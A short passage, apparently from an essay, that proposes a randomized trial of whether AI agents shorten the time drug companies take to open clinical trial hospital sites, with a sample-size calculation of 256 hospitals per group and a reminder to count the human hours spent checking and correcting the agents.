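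A company could test the smaller claim without waiting a decade. It could randomly assign agents to help open half of the hospitals in its trials and compare how long each group takes. Suppose opening a hospital takes about 31 weeks, with a standard deviation of 12 weeks, and the company wants to detect a saving of three weeks. A common rule of thumb, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is:

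hospitals per group = 16 × 12² / 3² = 256

A biotech with one drug could not reach 512 hospitals, but a large drug company or CRO could by combining several trials. It would also need to count the hours people spent checking and correcting the agents, since those could offset much of the time saved.
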